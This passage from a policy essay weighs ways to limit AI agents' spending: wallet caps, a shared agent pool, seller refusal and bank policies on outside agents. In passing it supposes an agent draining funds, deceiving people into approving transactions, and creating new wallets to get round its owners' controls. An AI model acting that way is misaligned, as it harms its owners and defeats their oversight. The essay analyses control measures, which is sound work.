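Wallet rules look like the best place to start, because they limit losses in advance and the burden falls mainly on people who choose to use agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an ordinary private key, which gives its holder complete control, is unsuitable for an agent. It recommends delegated authority, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, human approval above a threshold and a way to revoke access in an emergency. The wallet should enforce these limits, so that they still apply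 if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

Suppose the trading firm had used such a wallet, and the agent could hold at most $5,000 in bitcoin and send at most $2,000 a day to recipients the firm hadn't approved. When the firm revoked the agent's access to everything except the bitcoin on Monday, the agent would have kept $5,000, or $7,000 if it had already used that day's allowance, instead of up to $50,000. A $2,000 cap would also have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. Caps help much less if nobody checks the account. At $2,000 a day, the agent could drain the other $95,000 in 48 days, about half the time OpenAI took to find its case.

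One objection is that separate wallets tie up money, since each has to hold enough for its agent's busiest moment. *AgentBank* (Xiang, 2026) proposes a shared pool instead. Agents spend from it under mandates from their owners, with limits written into the blockchain program, and Xiang proves a bound on what a thief could take with a stolen agent key. The pool can be smaller than the sum of the separate wallets because agents rarely all need money at once. But it must be larger than the standard formula gives, because an event such as a market crash may make many agents spend at the same time.

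A firm that uses an agent to trade quickly won't want a person to approve every purchase, and Marino and Juels warn that agents might deceive people into approving transactions without proper checks. The larger weakness is that an agent can create a new wallet without asking anyone, so wallet rules would cover the money the firm provided but not money the agent earned or stole elsewhere.

Refusal by sellers could also stop the agent from spending that money, since it works regardless of where the money came from. It is also the only one of the three options that does much about bitcoin. Getting enough sellers to take part is difficult, because a seller who still accepts anonymous payment gets the business that others turn away, just as a haven that keeps bearer shares does when its neighbours ban them. A government could limit the burden on ordinary customers by requiring checks only on those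 who rent enough computing power to run a capable agent for months, if it could find a sensible threshold and stop people from splitting their orders to stay below it.

Some banks already refuse agents, though for other reasons. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they don't let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, while Wells Fargo allows it at the customer's own risk. Schwab's chief executive said that, 10 to 20 times a week, the firm blocks agents that try to move clients' money. Banks have a sound security reason for refusing, because they can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, and the agent gets the same permissions. But they also have a commercial motive. National Law Review cites an estimate that banks could lose $47 billion a year if agents moved customers' savings to accounts with better interest rates.

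If banks refuse all agents, the freezing problem could get worse. A bank balance was the easiest asset to freeze in the example. Some people who want an agent to handle money will give it a cryptocurrency wallet if it can't use a bank account, since blockchains accept payments from agents and humans alike. Banks could avoid this by offering accounts made for agents, with a named customer, a low limit and a separate password that the customer can cancel. Several banks are building their own agent tools, but so far they have mostly offered outside agents read-only access.
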